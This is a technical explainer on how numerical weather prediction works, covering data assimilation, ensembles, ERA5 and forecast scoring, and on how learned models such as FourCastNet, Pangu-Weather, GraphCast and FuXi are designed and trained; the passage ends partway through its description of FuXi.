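# Foundation models pretrained on Earth system data, and how learned weather forecasts compare with numerical prediction

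## How weather is forecast with physics, and how forecasts are scored

Numerical weather prediction (NWP) forecasts weather by solving the equations of atmospheric motion step by step on a computer. Weather services have used it for over half a century. Better observations, models and computers have extended useful lead time, the interval between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes, by about a day per decade. Since 2022, learned models have developed alongside NWP. They also step the atmosphere forward in time, but they do so with a neural network fitted to decades of past weather. Some learned models, called foundation models, are first trained at length on mixed Earth system data (pretraining), then trained more briefly for a single task (fine-tuning), such as forecasting or estimating local detail from a coarse map. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing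 Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that learned models now match or beat NWP on most headline scores, but that researchers still dispute whether the advantage extends to extreme weather.

Most learned models train on the output of a physics-based system, start from its estimate of the present atmosphere, and are scored against the same kind of estimate. This section therefore describes the physics-based system first.

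### From observations to the analysis

Learned forecasts are usually compared with the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental centre that specialises in forecasts roughly 3 to 15 days ahead. According to *From space to forecast*, by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and, after quality control, makes about 60 million available to the system. Most of these come from some 90 satellite instruments, and the rest are conventional measurements from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. At the Met Office, Britain's weather service, satellites supply 90 to 95% of the observations that enter the global system, but conventional measurements account for about 20% of the observations' total effect on the forecast (Met Office, 2025).

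Satellites measure radiances, the microwave or infrared radiation that rises from a deep layer of air, rather than temperature itself. Many different atmospheric states could produce the same reading. The forecasting system therefore computes the radiance that the satellite would record if the model's state were correct, and compares it with the measured radiance (ECMWF, 2020). The code that converts the model's state into a radiance is called an observation operator.

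Even 60 million observations leave most of the atmosphere unmeasured at any moment. Data assimilation fills the gaps by blending the observations with a short forecast that began some hours earlier, the first guess. The result, called the analysis, is the best available estimate of the present atmosphere and the starting point of the next forecast. ECMWF's method, four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), searches for the state x at the start of a time window that makes this quantity as small as possible:

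J(x) = ½ (x − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − x_b) + ½ (y − H(x))ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − H(x))

x_b is the first guess, and y holds all the observations in the window. H runs the forecast model from the start of the window to the time of each observation, then applies the observation operator. B describes the expected errors of the first guess, and R those of the observations. The first term penalises a state that differs from the first guess, and the second penalises one that doesn't match the observations. *The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) gives the full version, which has another term for instruments with a systematic bias.

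For a single temperature, the matrices are single numbers. Suppose the first guess is 14 °C with a typical error of 2 °C, and a thermometer reads 17 °C with a typical error of 1 °C. The error variances are 4 and 1, so the thermometer gets four times the weight, and J is smallest at 16.4 °C. In the real system, B also links places and variables, so one reading corrects the neighbouring air and the wind as well as the temperature. H contains the forecast model, so 4D-Var can also infer wind that no instrument measured, because a state with the wrong wind would carry humidity and cloud to the wrong place by the time the next satellite passes.

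### Stepping the equations forward

The model starts from the analysis, computes how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture change over a short interval, updates every value, and repeats. ESiWACE, a European project on weather and climate simulation, counts 6,599,680 columns in the global grid at the present spacing of about 9 km. Each column has 137 levels, which makes about 900 million grid points. *The Numerics of Physical Parametrization in the ECMWF Model* gives a time step of ten minutes at this resolution, so a 15-day forecast takes 2,160 steps.

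Much of the weather happens at scales too small for the model's grid to resolve. A thundercloud can be narrower than one 9 km cell, and turbulence and raindrop formation happen at far smaller scales. The model estimates the average effect of these processes on each cell from the values it does carry, a method called parameterisation. At every time step, the IFS first computes the resolved motion and then runs its parameterisations for radiation, convection, clouds, turbulence and the land surface. Their outputs include several of the quantities that people most want from a forecast, such as temperature two metres above the ground, precipitation and cloud cover (ECMWF, *Physical processes*).

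A parameterisation is an approximation, and its faults cause systematic errors. The IFS long produced too much showery rain offshore when the wind blew towards land, and too little inland. In Cycle 50r1, which became operational on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026), the convection scheme passes part of that rain to the cloud scheme, so that the wind can carry it. Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026), in *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*, found smaller rainfall errors against radar over northern central Europe and better forecasts of rainfall above 10 mm a day. But the ensemble's overall rainfall score became slightly worse, because it now produced light rain too often.

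### Why errors grow, and why centres run ensembles

The atmosphere is chaotic, so two states that differ by less than any instrument could detect diverge until they are no more alike than two random days of the same season. Every analysis contains small errors, so even a perfect model's forecasts eventually fail. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for global forecasts, cites estimates that put the intrinsic limit for forecasting mid-latitude weather at around 15 days and the limit in practice at around 10. By those estimates, better models would close about half of the five-day gap and better starting conditions the other half.

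Error growth also varies from day to day. Some situations are predictable for more than a week and others for only three days, and a single forecast does not show which kind it is for. Centres therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same time that together represent the uncertainty. ECMWF issued its first in 1992. The current one, described in ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*, consists of a control forecast from the unaltered analysis and 50 members with slightly altered starting states and model physics. To alter the starting states, ECMWF runs the data assimilation several times with perturbed observations and adds disturbances of the kind that grow fastest in the following days. During the forecast, random changes to the parameterisations represent the model's own error. If 30 of the 50 members bring a gale to a given harbour, the raw probability of a gale there is 60%.

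Each perturbed member is, on average, slightly less accurate than the control because forecasters deliberately add small errors to its starting state, but the ensemble is useful as a whole. The average of all members, called the ensemble mean, keeps the features on which they agree and smooths out those on which they disagree.

Most published studies compare learned models with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, or with its ensemble, IFS ENS. HRES no longer exists as a separate run. According to Chevallier and colleagues, Cycle 49r1, in operation from November 2024, made HRES identical to the ensemble control, and Cycle 50r1 runs only the control.

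### Reanalysis: ERA5 and its weak points

ECMWF changes its forecasting system once or twice a year, so an archive of its old analyses mixes changes in the weather with changes in the software. A reanalysis removes the effect of software changes by running one fixed assimilation system over the observations of past decades. Most learned models train on ERA5, ECMWF's fifth reanalysis. It uses the IFS version operational in 2016, on a grid of about 31 km with 137 levels, and gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour since 1940. Users generally download a version on a 0.25° latitude–longitude grid with 37 pressure levels.

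ERA5 uses the same software throughout, but the number of observations it takes in grew from about 0.75 million a day in 1979 to around 24 million a day by January 2019, as Hersbach and colleagues report. It is therefore more accurate for recent weather than for the 1970s, and changes in the observing network can look like changes in climate. The Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis* reports such false changes mainly in the upper stratosphere and above.

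Nor do the observations support every variable equally. Some values in ERA5 lie close to measurements, while others come almost wholly from the model, as the description by Hersbach and colleagues makes plain:

| Quantity in ERA5 | Where the value comes from |
| --- | --- |
| Temperature and wind aloft | Model corrected by balloons, aircraft and satellites |
| Wind at 10 m over sea | Model corrected by ships, buoys and satellite radar |
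| Wind at 10 m over land | Model; the assimilation leaves out station winds |
| Temperature at 2 m over land | Model corrected by stations, in a separate land analysis |
| Temperature at 2 m over sea | Model's first guess, with no direct correction |
| Precipitation | Short model forecasts; since 2009 the assimilation has also used radar and gauge data from the USA |
| Wind gusts | Short model forecasts |

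Rainfall is ERA5's best-known weak point. Rasp and colleagues advise caution with any score that uses ERA5 rainfall as the truth, because it sometimes differs widely from rain gauge measurements. Hersbach and colleagues describe "rain bombs", absurdly large rainfall totals at single grid points, which occur about ten times a year, mostly in African highlands.

ERA5 also underestimates peak winds in storms. When storm Lothar crossed western Europe on 26 December 1999, ERA5 had its central pressure right to within 1 hPa at 10:00 and 11:00 UTC, but the strongest gusts in ERA5 reached 42 m/s, while instruments in the Black Forest recorded 59 m/s. A 31 km grid cell is too coarse for the narrow zone where a storm's winds are strongest, and the problem is worse in the core of a tropical cyclone. For cyclones, researchers often use best-track data instead, which are the positions and intensities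 that warning centres settle on after reviewing all the evidence on each storm. ERA5 can also overestimate winds. Until ECMWF added a check in February 2020, it contained impossibly strong near-surface winds up to once or twice a year, in one case around 300 m/s. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) reports another fault, found using a learned model.

ERA5 also uses later observations than a live forecast can. It assimilates observations in 12-hour windows, from 21:00 to 09:00 and from 09:00 to 21:00 UTC, so its state for midnight reflects measurements made up to nine hours later. The operational analysis includes measurements made up to only three hours later. Rasp and colleagues cite tests in which GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, had errors up to 5% larger when it started at the hours for which ERA5 also includes only three hours of later measurements.

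A successor, ERA6, is in production. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues plan for it to cover more than 75 years, and to release the period from 2007 onwards first (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*).

### Other data that serve for training and testing

NASA produces its own reanalysis, MERRA-2, which starts in 1980 and has a grid of roughly 50 km. It uses a different model and assimilation method, and the two reanalyses differ where observations are sparse. In 1994, during a gap in satellite ozone measurements, MERRA-2 produced no Antarctic ozone hole.

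CMIP6, the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, collects simulations from climate models around the world. The simulations are not corrected with observations as they run, so the weather simulated for 3 March 1995 is plausible for early March but unrelated to the actual weather on that date. CMIP6 provides a large amount of physically consistent weather data, including data for climates that have not yet occurred, but the data also contain each model's biases.

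Operational analyses are the estimates of the atmosphere's state that a forecaster has at the start of a forecast. Studies of learned models often use HRES-fc0, the initial state of an HRES forecast, both as a starting point and as the truth for scoring. Its finer grid produces stronger storms than ERA5's, but its characteristics change with each upgrade of the IFS.

### Scoring a forecast

The commonest score is the root mean square error (RMSE). It takes the difference between forecast f and truth o at every grid point and every forecast time, squares it, averages, and takes the square root:

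RMSE = √( mean of w · (f − o)² )

The weight w corrects for the shape of the grid. Lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so a cell at 60° latitude covers half the area of one at the equator, and w gives it half the weight. Without this correction, the polar regions would count too heavily in the average. Rasp and colleagues first bring all forecasts to a common 1.5° grid, so that coarse models are not penalized for their resolution, and then score a short list of variables. Z500 appears most often. It is the geopotential at the 500 hPa pressure level, in effect the height of that level, about 5.5 km up, and it shows the large waves that steer weather systems. They score learned models against ERA5 and the IFS against HRES-fc0. Messori and colleagues point out that the choice of reference data can reverse a ranking.

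RMSE favors forecasting the average of the possible outcomes, even when that average is weather that will not occur. Suppose tomorrow will be either 18 °C or 24 °C with equal probability, depending on when a front arrives. A forecaster who always says 24 °C is right half the time and 6 °C off the other half, for an RMSE of about 4.2 °C. Always saying 21 °C gives a lower RMSE of 3 °C, although the forecast is never right. For the same reason, the ensemble mean has a lower RMSE than HRES at longer lead times.

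The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) measures whether the forecast puts the departures from normal in the right places. It subtracts the climatology, the long-term average for that place, date and hour, from both forecast and truth, and correlates what remains:

ACC = Σ w f′o′ / √( Σ w f′² · Σ w o′² )

where f′ and o′ are the two anomalies and the sums run over the grid. A perfect forecast scores 1 and the climatology scores 0. ECMWF holds that below 0.6 the placing of large weather systems no longer has value to forecasters, and statements that a model is "skilful to nine days" usually refer to that threshold.

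Probability forecasts need different scores, such as the Brier score for yes-or-no events. It is the mean of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 60% forecast of a gale scores 0.16 if the gale comes and 0.36 if it does not. The raw score is misleading for rare events, because a forecaster who always gives zero probability to an event that occurs on one day in a hundred scores 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0. Studies therefore often quote a Brier skill score, the fractional improvement over a forecast that always gives the climatological frequency.

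The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the idea from one event to the whole range of a variable. For an ensemble and an observed value y,

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecast distribution and E denotes the average over draws. The first term is the typical distance of a member from the truth. The second gives credit for spread, without which the best strategy would be to make all members alike. Lower is better, and on average over many forecasts no distribution scores better than the true one.

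For example, a two-member ensemble might forecast 18 °C and 24 °C on a day when the observed temperature is 24 °C. The members' errors are 6 and 0 °C, so the first term of the CRPS, the average error, is 3 °C. Two random draws are equally likely to be the same member or different ones, so their average distance is also 3 °C. Subtracting half of that gives a CRPS of 1.5 °C. If the ensemble mean, 21 °C, were issued as a single forecast, the spread term would be zero and the CRPS would equal the absolute error, 3 °C. The ensemble's CRPS can also be calculated from Brier scores. For every threshold between 18 and 24 °C, the ensemble gave a 50% chance that the temperature would be below it. The observed temperature was not below any of these thresholds, so the Brier score is 0.25 for each, which adds up to 1.5 °C over the 6 degrees.

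Published figures often use a slightly different estimator, which compares each member only with the others. For the same two members, it gives a second term of 3 and a score of 0, and the score would be 0 for any observation between 18 and 24 °C. This is not an error, because the adjusted estimator estimates the score of an unlimited ensemble from the same system, and its results are meaningful only when averaged over many cases. The plain formula scores the two members as if they were the entire forecast, so it penalises small ensembles.

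The spread-skill ratio, which applies only to ensembles, is the spread of the members divided by the RMSE of the ensemble mean. In a well-calibrated ensemble the two should match on average, giving a ratio close to 1. A ratio below 1 indicates an overconfident ensemble, in which the real weather falls outside the range of the members too often.

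## How FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast compute a forecast

Three learned models that appeared in 2022 set the basic design for later ones. NVIDIA and its academic partners published FourCastNet in February, Huawei Cloud published Pangu-Weather in November, and Google DeepMind and Google Research published GraphCast in December. FuXi, from Fudan University in Shanghai, followed in June 2023. All four forecast the whole globe on ERA5's 0.25° grid. Their successors include ECMWF's AIFS, Google DeepMind's GenCast and FGN, and NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3, which still advance the forecast in the same step-by-step loop.

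### The shared recipe

A learned model takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state some hours later. The state is a stack of maps, one for each variable at each height, each with 721 rows of latitude and 1,440 columns of longitude. GraphCast uses 227 maps, so each state contains about 236 million numbers.

Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write the step as

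x̂(t+Δt) = x(t) + f_θ( x(t), x(t−Δt), … )

Here x is the state in the data, x̂ is the prediction and Δt is the time step, usually six hours. The neural network f_θ is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, and θ stands for its parameters, which are millions of adjustable numbers. In this form the network computes only the change since the last state, as GraphCast does. FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and FuXi output the new state directly.

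Training starts from random parameters. The training program picks a moment in ERA5, such as 06:00 on 3 March 1995, and runs the network on the state at that time. It compares the output with ERA5's state for 12:00 and combines all the differences into one number, the loss. It then uses calculus to find how each parameter affects the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. GraphCast's training took 311,000 such updates, each based on 32 examples. The procedure doesn't include the equations of motion, so the network learns any physics it reproduces from the pairs of states.

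*FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022) trained on 54,020 six-hourly states from 1979 to 2015, used 2016 and 2017 to choose settings, and tested on 2018. Pangu-Weather trained on every hour from 1979 to 2017, which gave it 341,880 starting times, though states an hour apart differ little. The FourCastNet and FuXi papers call this first, one-step training phase pretraining. It uses only ERA5 and trains only for forecasting, so it is much narrower than the pretraining of a foundation model.

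A trained network predicts the weather one time step ahead. Longer forecasts feed each output back in as the next input, a loop called the rollout. A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps, whereas the IFS, whose time steps last minutes, needs more than a thousand.

### The loss and its weights

Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, give the most explicit version of the loss:

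L = average over forecasts, rollout steps and grid points i of Σ_j s_j · w_j · a_i · (x̂_ij − x_ij)²

The index j runs over every variable at every level. Without weights, the sum would depend mostly on the variables' units, because geopotential at 500 hPa is around 54,000 m²/s² while specific humidity is a few thousandths of a kilogram per kilogram.

The factor s_j, which is one divided by the variance of the variable's six-hour changes, removes the units. Suppose the temperature at some level typically changes by 2 °C in six hours and the geopotential by 200 m²/s². Errors of 1 °C and 100 m²/s² are then each half a typical change. Their squares are 1 and 10,000, but after division by 4 and 40,000 both become 0.25. This scaling also penalizes errors in slow variables more heavily, because even a small error is large compared with their usual change.

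The factor a_i is the area of the grid cell, scaled so that the average is one, and serves the same purpose as the latitude weight in the RMSE.

The factor w_j sets how much each variable counts at each level in GraphCast's training loss. For each of the six upper-air variables, the weights over the 37 pressure levels add up to one and are proportional to pressure, so the 1000 hPa level counts 20 times as much as the 50 hPa level. Lam and colleagues use pressure as a stand-in for air density. They set the weights of the surface variables by hand to make accuracy on the validation years roughly even across variables. Temperature at 2 m has a weight of 1, as much as all 37 levels of an upper-air variable together. The two components of the 10 m wind, sea-level pressure and precipitation have 0.1 each. The weights add up to 7.4, so precipitation has 1.4% of the total, and the levels at 50 hPa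 and higher altitudes have 0.66%. GraphCast's results against HRES are also weakest in this part of the atmosphere.

Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained Pangu-Weather on the absolute error rather than the squared error. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, the journal version of their paper, describes how they gave each variable a weight inversely proportional to its average loss in an early version of the network. Geopotential got a weight of 3.00 and specific humidity 0.60, and the surface variables as a group counted a quarter as much as the upper-air ones. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *FuXi*, also used the absolute error, weighted by latitude but not by variable. Pathak and colleagues gave FourCastNet's 20 variables equal weight.

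A squared loss, like the RMSE, favours the mean of the possible outcomes. Beucler and colleagues point out that an absolute loss favours the median. Both the mean and the median are smoother than real weather.

### FourCastNet: mixing the map in Fourier space

FourCastNet forecasts 20 variables. Five describe the surface, 14 describe wind, temperature, humidity and geopotential at four pressure levels, and one gives the total water vapour in the column of air. The network drops one row of latitude to get a 720 × 1,440 grid and cuts it into square patches. With patches of 8 × 8 points, there are 90 × 180 = 16,200 patches. Each patch holds 64 points × 20 variables = 1,280 numbers, which the network converts into a token, a list of numbers of fixed length. It adds to each token a second list that encodes the patch's position on the map.

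A storm's next six hours depend on its surroundings, so tokens have to exchange information. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, usually do this with self-attention, which compares every token with every other. With 16,200 tokens, that would take about 262 million comparisons per layer. A convolutional network combines only neighbouring points, so it needs many layers to carry information across an ocean. Pathak and colleagues estimated that an earlier 19-layer convolutional weather model would need 83 GB of memory per training example at 0.25°, against about 10 GB for FourCastNet.

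FourCastNet instead uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites a map as a sum of waves of different lengths and directions. Each layer mixes the tokens X in three moves:

1. z = DFT(X). The discrete Fourier transform turns the sheet of tokens into wave coefficients.
2. z̃ = S_λ( MLP(z) ). A small neural network, the same one for every wave, changes the coefficients. The function S_λ then moves each result towards zero by λ and sets it to zero if it is smaller than λ. With λ = 0.01, a coefficient of 0.05 becomes 0.04 and one of 0.008 disappears.
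3. y = IDFT(z̃) + X. The inverse transform returns to the map, and the layer adds the original tokens back in.

Every wave coefficient depends on the entire map, and changing one coefficient changes the map everywhere, so a single layer connects the whole globe. The fast Fourier transform does this with work proportional to N log N for N tokens, rather than N². A second small network then mixes the numbers within each token. After several such layers, a final step turns the tokens back into patches of the new weather map.

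FourCastNet estimates precipitation with a second network, which takes the main network's output as its input. Pathak and colleagues left rain out of the main network because most grid points have none at a given time, a few have a great deal, and the last six hours of rain have little influence on wind, pressure and temperature. They also replaced the rainfall total TP with log(1 + TP/ε), where ε is 0.01 mm. This turns 1 mm into about 4.6 and 50 mm into about 8.5, so that a few downpours don't dominate the training.

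### Why FourCastNet moved to a sphere

The discrete Fourier transform treats a map as a tile that repeats in all directions. From east to west this is correct, because 180°W meets 180°E. From north to south it wrongly joins the top row to the bottom row, making the North Pole a neighbour of the South Pole. The flat map also stretches the polar regions, so a shift by one column is about 28 km at the equator and almost nothing beside the pole, yet the transform treats the two shifts as equal. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) notes that, in general, a sphere has no globally defined shifts and its natural movements are rotations.

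Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2023), in *Spherical Fourier Neural Operators*, ran several networks for 730 steps, about six months, and mapped the temperature over Antarctica. The type of network used in FourCastNet broke down early and produced artefacts everywhere. A related network, which also treats the globe as flat, did better, but its artefacts grew over time and were worse towards the poles.

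Their remedy was to replace flat waves with spherical harmonics, the wave patterns that fit on a sphere. A degree l sets how fine the pattern is, and an order m sets how it varies with longitude. The new layer computes the coefficient û(l, m) of every pattern in the map and multiplies it by a learned number that depends on l alone:

û(l, m) → κ(l) · û(l, m)

Rotating the globe mixes each pattern only with others of the same degree. Since all patterns of one degree get the same factor, rotating the map before the layer gives the same result as rotating it afterward. The layer therefore treats a depression over Canada the same way as an identical one over Siberia. Using one factor per degree also means that a layer with 100 degrees needs only 100 learned factors, instead of the 5,050 it would need if spherical waves directly replaced flat ones. Because the Earth has mountains and oceans in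 fixed places, the network can add position information separately.

The spherical version stayed stable for 1,460 steps, or a full year, while a comparable flat network stayed stable for only about 100 steps, or 25 days. The simulated year looked like plausible weather, but it was not a forecast of individual days, which no model can make that far ahead. According to *A library for differentiable signal processing and machine learning on the sphere* (2026), FourCastNet 3 combines these global layers with local ones on the sphere to capture small features as well as planetary waves.

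### Pangu-Weather: height as a dimension, and four step lengths

FourCastNet stacks variables from different heights in the same token. Wind at 850 hPa and wind at 500 hPa are separate entries, and nothing in the network's structure marks one as lying above the other. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022) argued in *Pangu-Weather* that this was one of two reasons learned models were less accurate than NWP. Convection and radiation act through the depth of the atmosphere, and the relations between neighbouring patches of air change quickly with height.

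Pangu-Weather treats the atmosphere as a three-dimensional block. It forecasts geopotential, specific humidity, temperature and two wind components at 13 pressure levels, plus four surface variables, for a total of 69 maps. It first divides the upper-air data into boxes of two levels × 4 × 4 grid points and the surface data into squares of 4 × 4 grid points. Each box or square becomes one token, which gives seven upper-air layers and one surface layer of 360 × 181 tokens each, or 521,280 tokens in total.

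The tokens then pass through 16 transformer blocks, eight in an encoder and eight in a decoder. After the first two blocks the network merges neighbouring tokens to halve the horizontal resolution, and it restores the resolution before the last two. A direct link carries the fine detail from the second block across to the end. Each block uses self-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = SoftMax( QKᵀ/√D + B ) V

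For each token, the block computes three lists of D numbers, a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of Q, K and V. It compares the token's query with the other tokens' keys, and SoftMax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. The token's new content is the weighted average of the values.

Comparing half a million tokens with each other would take too much computation, so Bi and colleagues adopted a method from the Swin transformer, an image network. Attention operates only within windows of at most 2 × 12 × 6 = 144 tokens, which cover 12° of longitude and 6° of latitude at full resolution. The windows shift by half their width from one block to the next, so information can cross the old boundaries. Windows at the left and right edges of the map are joined because longitude is circular.

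Most of the Earth-specific design is in the term B, the positional bias. In an image network, B depends only on how far apart two tokens are, because an object looks the same anywhere in a photograph. On a latitude–longitude map, two neighbouring tokens lie much closer together in Greenland than in Kenya, and typical wind and temperature depend on latitude and height. Pangu-Weather therefore learns a separate set of biases for each band of latitude and range of height, shared across all longitudes. This multiplies the number of bias parameters by 527 without adding computation, and Bi and colleagues found that it made training converge faster. Each network has about 64 million parameters.

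Their other diagnosis was that FourCastNet took too many steps. They therefore trained four separate networks with the same design, which step forward 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and combined them by a greedy rule: always take the longest step that still fits. A 79-hour forecast works like this:

- Three calls to the 24-hour network reach hour 72.
- One call to the 6-hour network reaches hour 78.
- One call to the 1-hour network reaches hour 79.

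A 79-hour forecast takes five calls, compared with 79 using the 1-hour network alone. The greedy rule always gives the fewest possible calls because each step length is a multiple of the next shorter one. Any hour in a seven-day forecast can be reached in at most 12 calls.

The rule can make forecasts for consecutive hours inconsistent. Hour 24 takes one call to the 24-hour network, while hour 23 takes three 6-hour steps, one 3-hour step and two 1-hour steps. The two forecasts share only the starting state, so nothing forces the weather at hour 24 to follow smoothly from the weather at hour 23. Bi and colleagues list this temporal inconsistency among the model's limitations. It would matter most to a user who needs an hour-by-hour sequence, such as the passage of a front over a wind farm.

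### GraphCast: from the grid to a mesh and back

GraphCast has the most detailed state of the three models. It forecasts six variables at 37 pressure levels and five at the surface, including precipitation, which it predicts in the same loop as the other variables. It starts from the current state and the one six hours earlier. The pair shows how the atmosphere is changing and can partly make up for what a single analysis misses. In early experiments, Lam and colleagues found that two states worked better than one, but a third did not help enough to justify the extra memory.

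The network takes 474 numbers as input for each grid point. Of these, 454 are the 227 variables at the two times. Another 15 give the incoming sunlight, time of day and time of year at the previous, current and next steps, all of which can be computed in advance. The last five are fixed for each point and describe whether it is land or sea, its height, and its position.

The network does most of its computation on a mesh with nearly even spacing, because a latitude–longitude grid would waste effort at the poles, where its points crowd together. Lam and colleagues built the mesh from an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. They split every triangle into four and pushed the new corners out to the surface of the sphere, six times in all. The finest mesh has 40,962 nodes, one for about every 25 grid points, and neighbouring nodes are roughly 110 km apart.

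The nodes of each coarser mesh are also nodes of the finer ones, so Lam and colleagues could keep the connections from every stage. The resulting multi-mesh has 327,660 one-way connections. Three quarters are the short links of the finest mesh, and the longest are the edges of the original icosahedron, about 7,000 km each.

A forecast step has three stages:

1. The encoder transfers the data to the mesh. Each grid point sends information to the mesh nodes close to it.
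2. The processor passes messages along the mesh 16 times. In every round, a small network computes a message for each connection from the contents of that connection and of the two nodes it joins. Each node then adds up its incoming messages, and another small network uses the sum to update the node. Each of the 16 rounds has its own parameters.
3. The decoder returns to the grid. Each grid point takes information from the three corners of the mesh triangle around it, and a last small network turns this into 227 changes, which the model adds to the current state.

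The long links are why 16 rounds are enough. With only the short links, a signal could travel at most about 1,800 km in one six-hour forecast step, less than the distance a 100 m/s jet stream carries air in that time. The long links let information travel from one ocean to another in a few rounds.

Message passing combines information from different places, much as attention does, but the mesh fixes in advance which places exchange information. GraphCast has only 36.7 million parameters, about a seventh of the total in Pangu-Weather's four networks, because it applies the same small networks to every node and connection across the globe.

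### The designs side by side

| | FourCastNet | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | FuXi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variables forecast | 20, plus precipitation from a second network | 69 | 227 | 70 |
| Pressure levels | 4 | 13 | 37 | 13 |
| Resolution | 0.25° | 0.25° | 0.25° | 0.25° |
| Training years | 1979–2015 | 1979–2017 | 1979–2017 | 1979–2015 |
| States used as input | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Time step | 6 h | 1, 3, 6 and 24 h | 6 h | 6 h |
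| How places exchange information | Fourier waves | Attention in 3D windows | Messages on a mesh | Attention in 2D windows |
| Size | About 10 GB of memory per training example | About 64 million parameters in each of 4 networks | 36.7 million parameters | 48 transformer blocks in each of 3 networks |
| Longest rollout in training | 2 steps (12 h) | 1 step | 12 steps (3 days) | 12 steps (3 days) per fine-tuning stage |

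GraphCast has several versions with different parameters. Lam and colleagues trained candidate designs on data up to 2015 and chose among them by their accuracy on 2016 and 2017. They then trained four versions of the chosen design on data ending in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020, and tested each on later years. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) uses benchmark data in which the GraphCast version was trained on data up to 2019. Results from different papers are therefore not always for the same version.

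The designs also differ in too many ways for their scores to show which choices improved accuracy. Lam and colleagues found GraphCast more accurate than Pangu-Weather on 99.2% of 252 targets, but GraphCast had nearly three times as many vertical levels, used a second input state and was trained over three-day rollouts, so its mesh may account for only part of the difference.

Researchers disagree about how much network architecture matters. *ArchesWeatherGen*, a 2026 paper on a newer learned model, gives the case for building in physical knowledge, such as local 3D attention or a spherical mesh. In its account, such networks generalise better, and forecasters trust them more readily because they resemble NWP models. Beucler and colleagues consider architecture less and less of a bottleneck, citing design studies in which no family of networks stood out once the models were large enough and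 well trained. The two positions are partly compatible. Building in spherical geometry clearly helped FourCastNet's successor in rollouts of several months, but training may matter more for forecasts of a week or two.

### How errors build up in a rollout, and what each design does about it

After the first step, a learned model's input is its own output instead of ERA5 data, and that output contains errors. These errors grow because the atmosphere is chaotic, as they do in NWP. The output also differs slightly from any state in the training data. For example, it may be a little too smooth, or its wind and pressure may not quite match. The network has no equations that would bring the state back towards something physically possible. Chen and colleagues attribute the unrealistic values that can appear in long rollouts to this lack of constraints.

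A simple calculation shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose each call to the network adds an error ε, and the error already present grows by a factor g during the step. After n calls the total is

E = ε (1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹)

If each call to the network adds an error ε and errors double every two days, the total error after a week is about 25ε with seven daily steps and about 709ε with 168 hourly steps. For the hourly network to be more accurate, its error per call would have to be less than a 28th of the daily network's. This assumes that all the errors are in the same direction. If they were independent and partly cancelled out, about a sixth would be enough.

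Bi and colleagues tested this on March 2018. They made seven-day forecasts using only their 1-hour, 3-hour, 6-hour or 24-hour network, which took 168, 56, 28 and 7 calls respectively. The 1-hour network's accuracy collapsed, the 6-hour network's fell quickly, and the 24-hour network stayed far more accurate. One month is a short test, but the differences were large. They did not use steps longer than 24 hours because longer steps are much harder to learn, and a 28-day step did not work with their network.

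Multi-step fine-tuning, the alternative to taking fewer steps, trains the model on the rollout itself. Pathak and colleagues first trained FourCastNet on single steps for 80 passes through the data. For another 50 passes, they used the network to forecast six hours ahead, fed that forecast back in to reach twelve hours, and added the two losses. The second loss penalises errors in the first forecast that make the next one worse, so the network is trained partly on its own imperfect output.

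This method needs more memory because the computer has to keep the intermediate results of every step in the chain to adjust the parameters, so two steps need twice the memory of one. Bi and colleagues rejected the method for Pangu-Weather because the memory demand would have forced them to use a smaller network, and they also feared unstable training.

Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on much longer rollouts, despite the extra computation. After 300,000 single-step updates, they trained it for 11,000 more on rollouts that grew from 2 steps to 12, adding one step every 1,000 updates. They computed gradients through every step of each rollout and used a learning rate thousands of times lower than the peak in the first phase. To fit three days of forecast into the 32 GB of memory on one processor, they stored numbers at half the usual precision and recomputed some intermediate results instead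 of storing them. Starting with short rollouts made sense because the early network's forecasts would have drifted too far over 12 steps for it to learn much from them.

Lam and colleagues varied the number of steps in GraphCast's training rollouts and found that longer rollouts improved forecasts at long lead times but worsened them at short ones. The network uses the same parameters for both. A smoother forecast has a lower expected error at day three, when the exact position of a front is uncertain, but a higher one at six hours, when the position is well known.

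FuXi gets around this compromise with three sets of parameters. Its basic network takes two states of 70 variables and compresses them to a 180 × 360 grid, then to 90 × 180, where 48 blocks of windowed attention do most of the work. Chen and colleagues first trained it on single steps. They then made three specialists:

- **FuXi-Short** covers days 0 to 5. It started from the basic network and went through fine-tuning on rollouts of 2 to 12 steps.
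- **FuXi-Medium** covers days 5 to 10. It started from FuXi-Short's parameters, and its training inputs were FuXi-Short's own five-day forecasts.
- **FuXi-Long** covers days 10 to 15 and follows FuXi-Medium in the same way.

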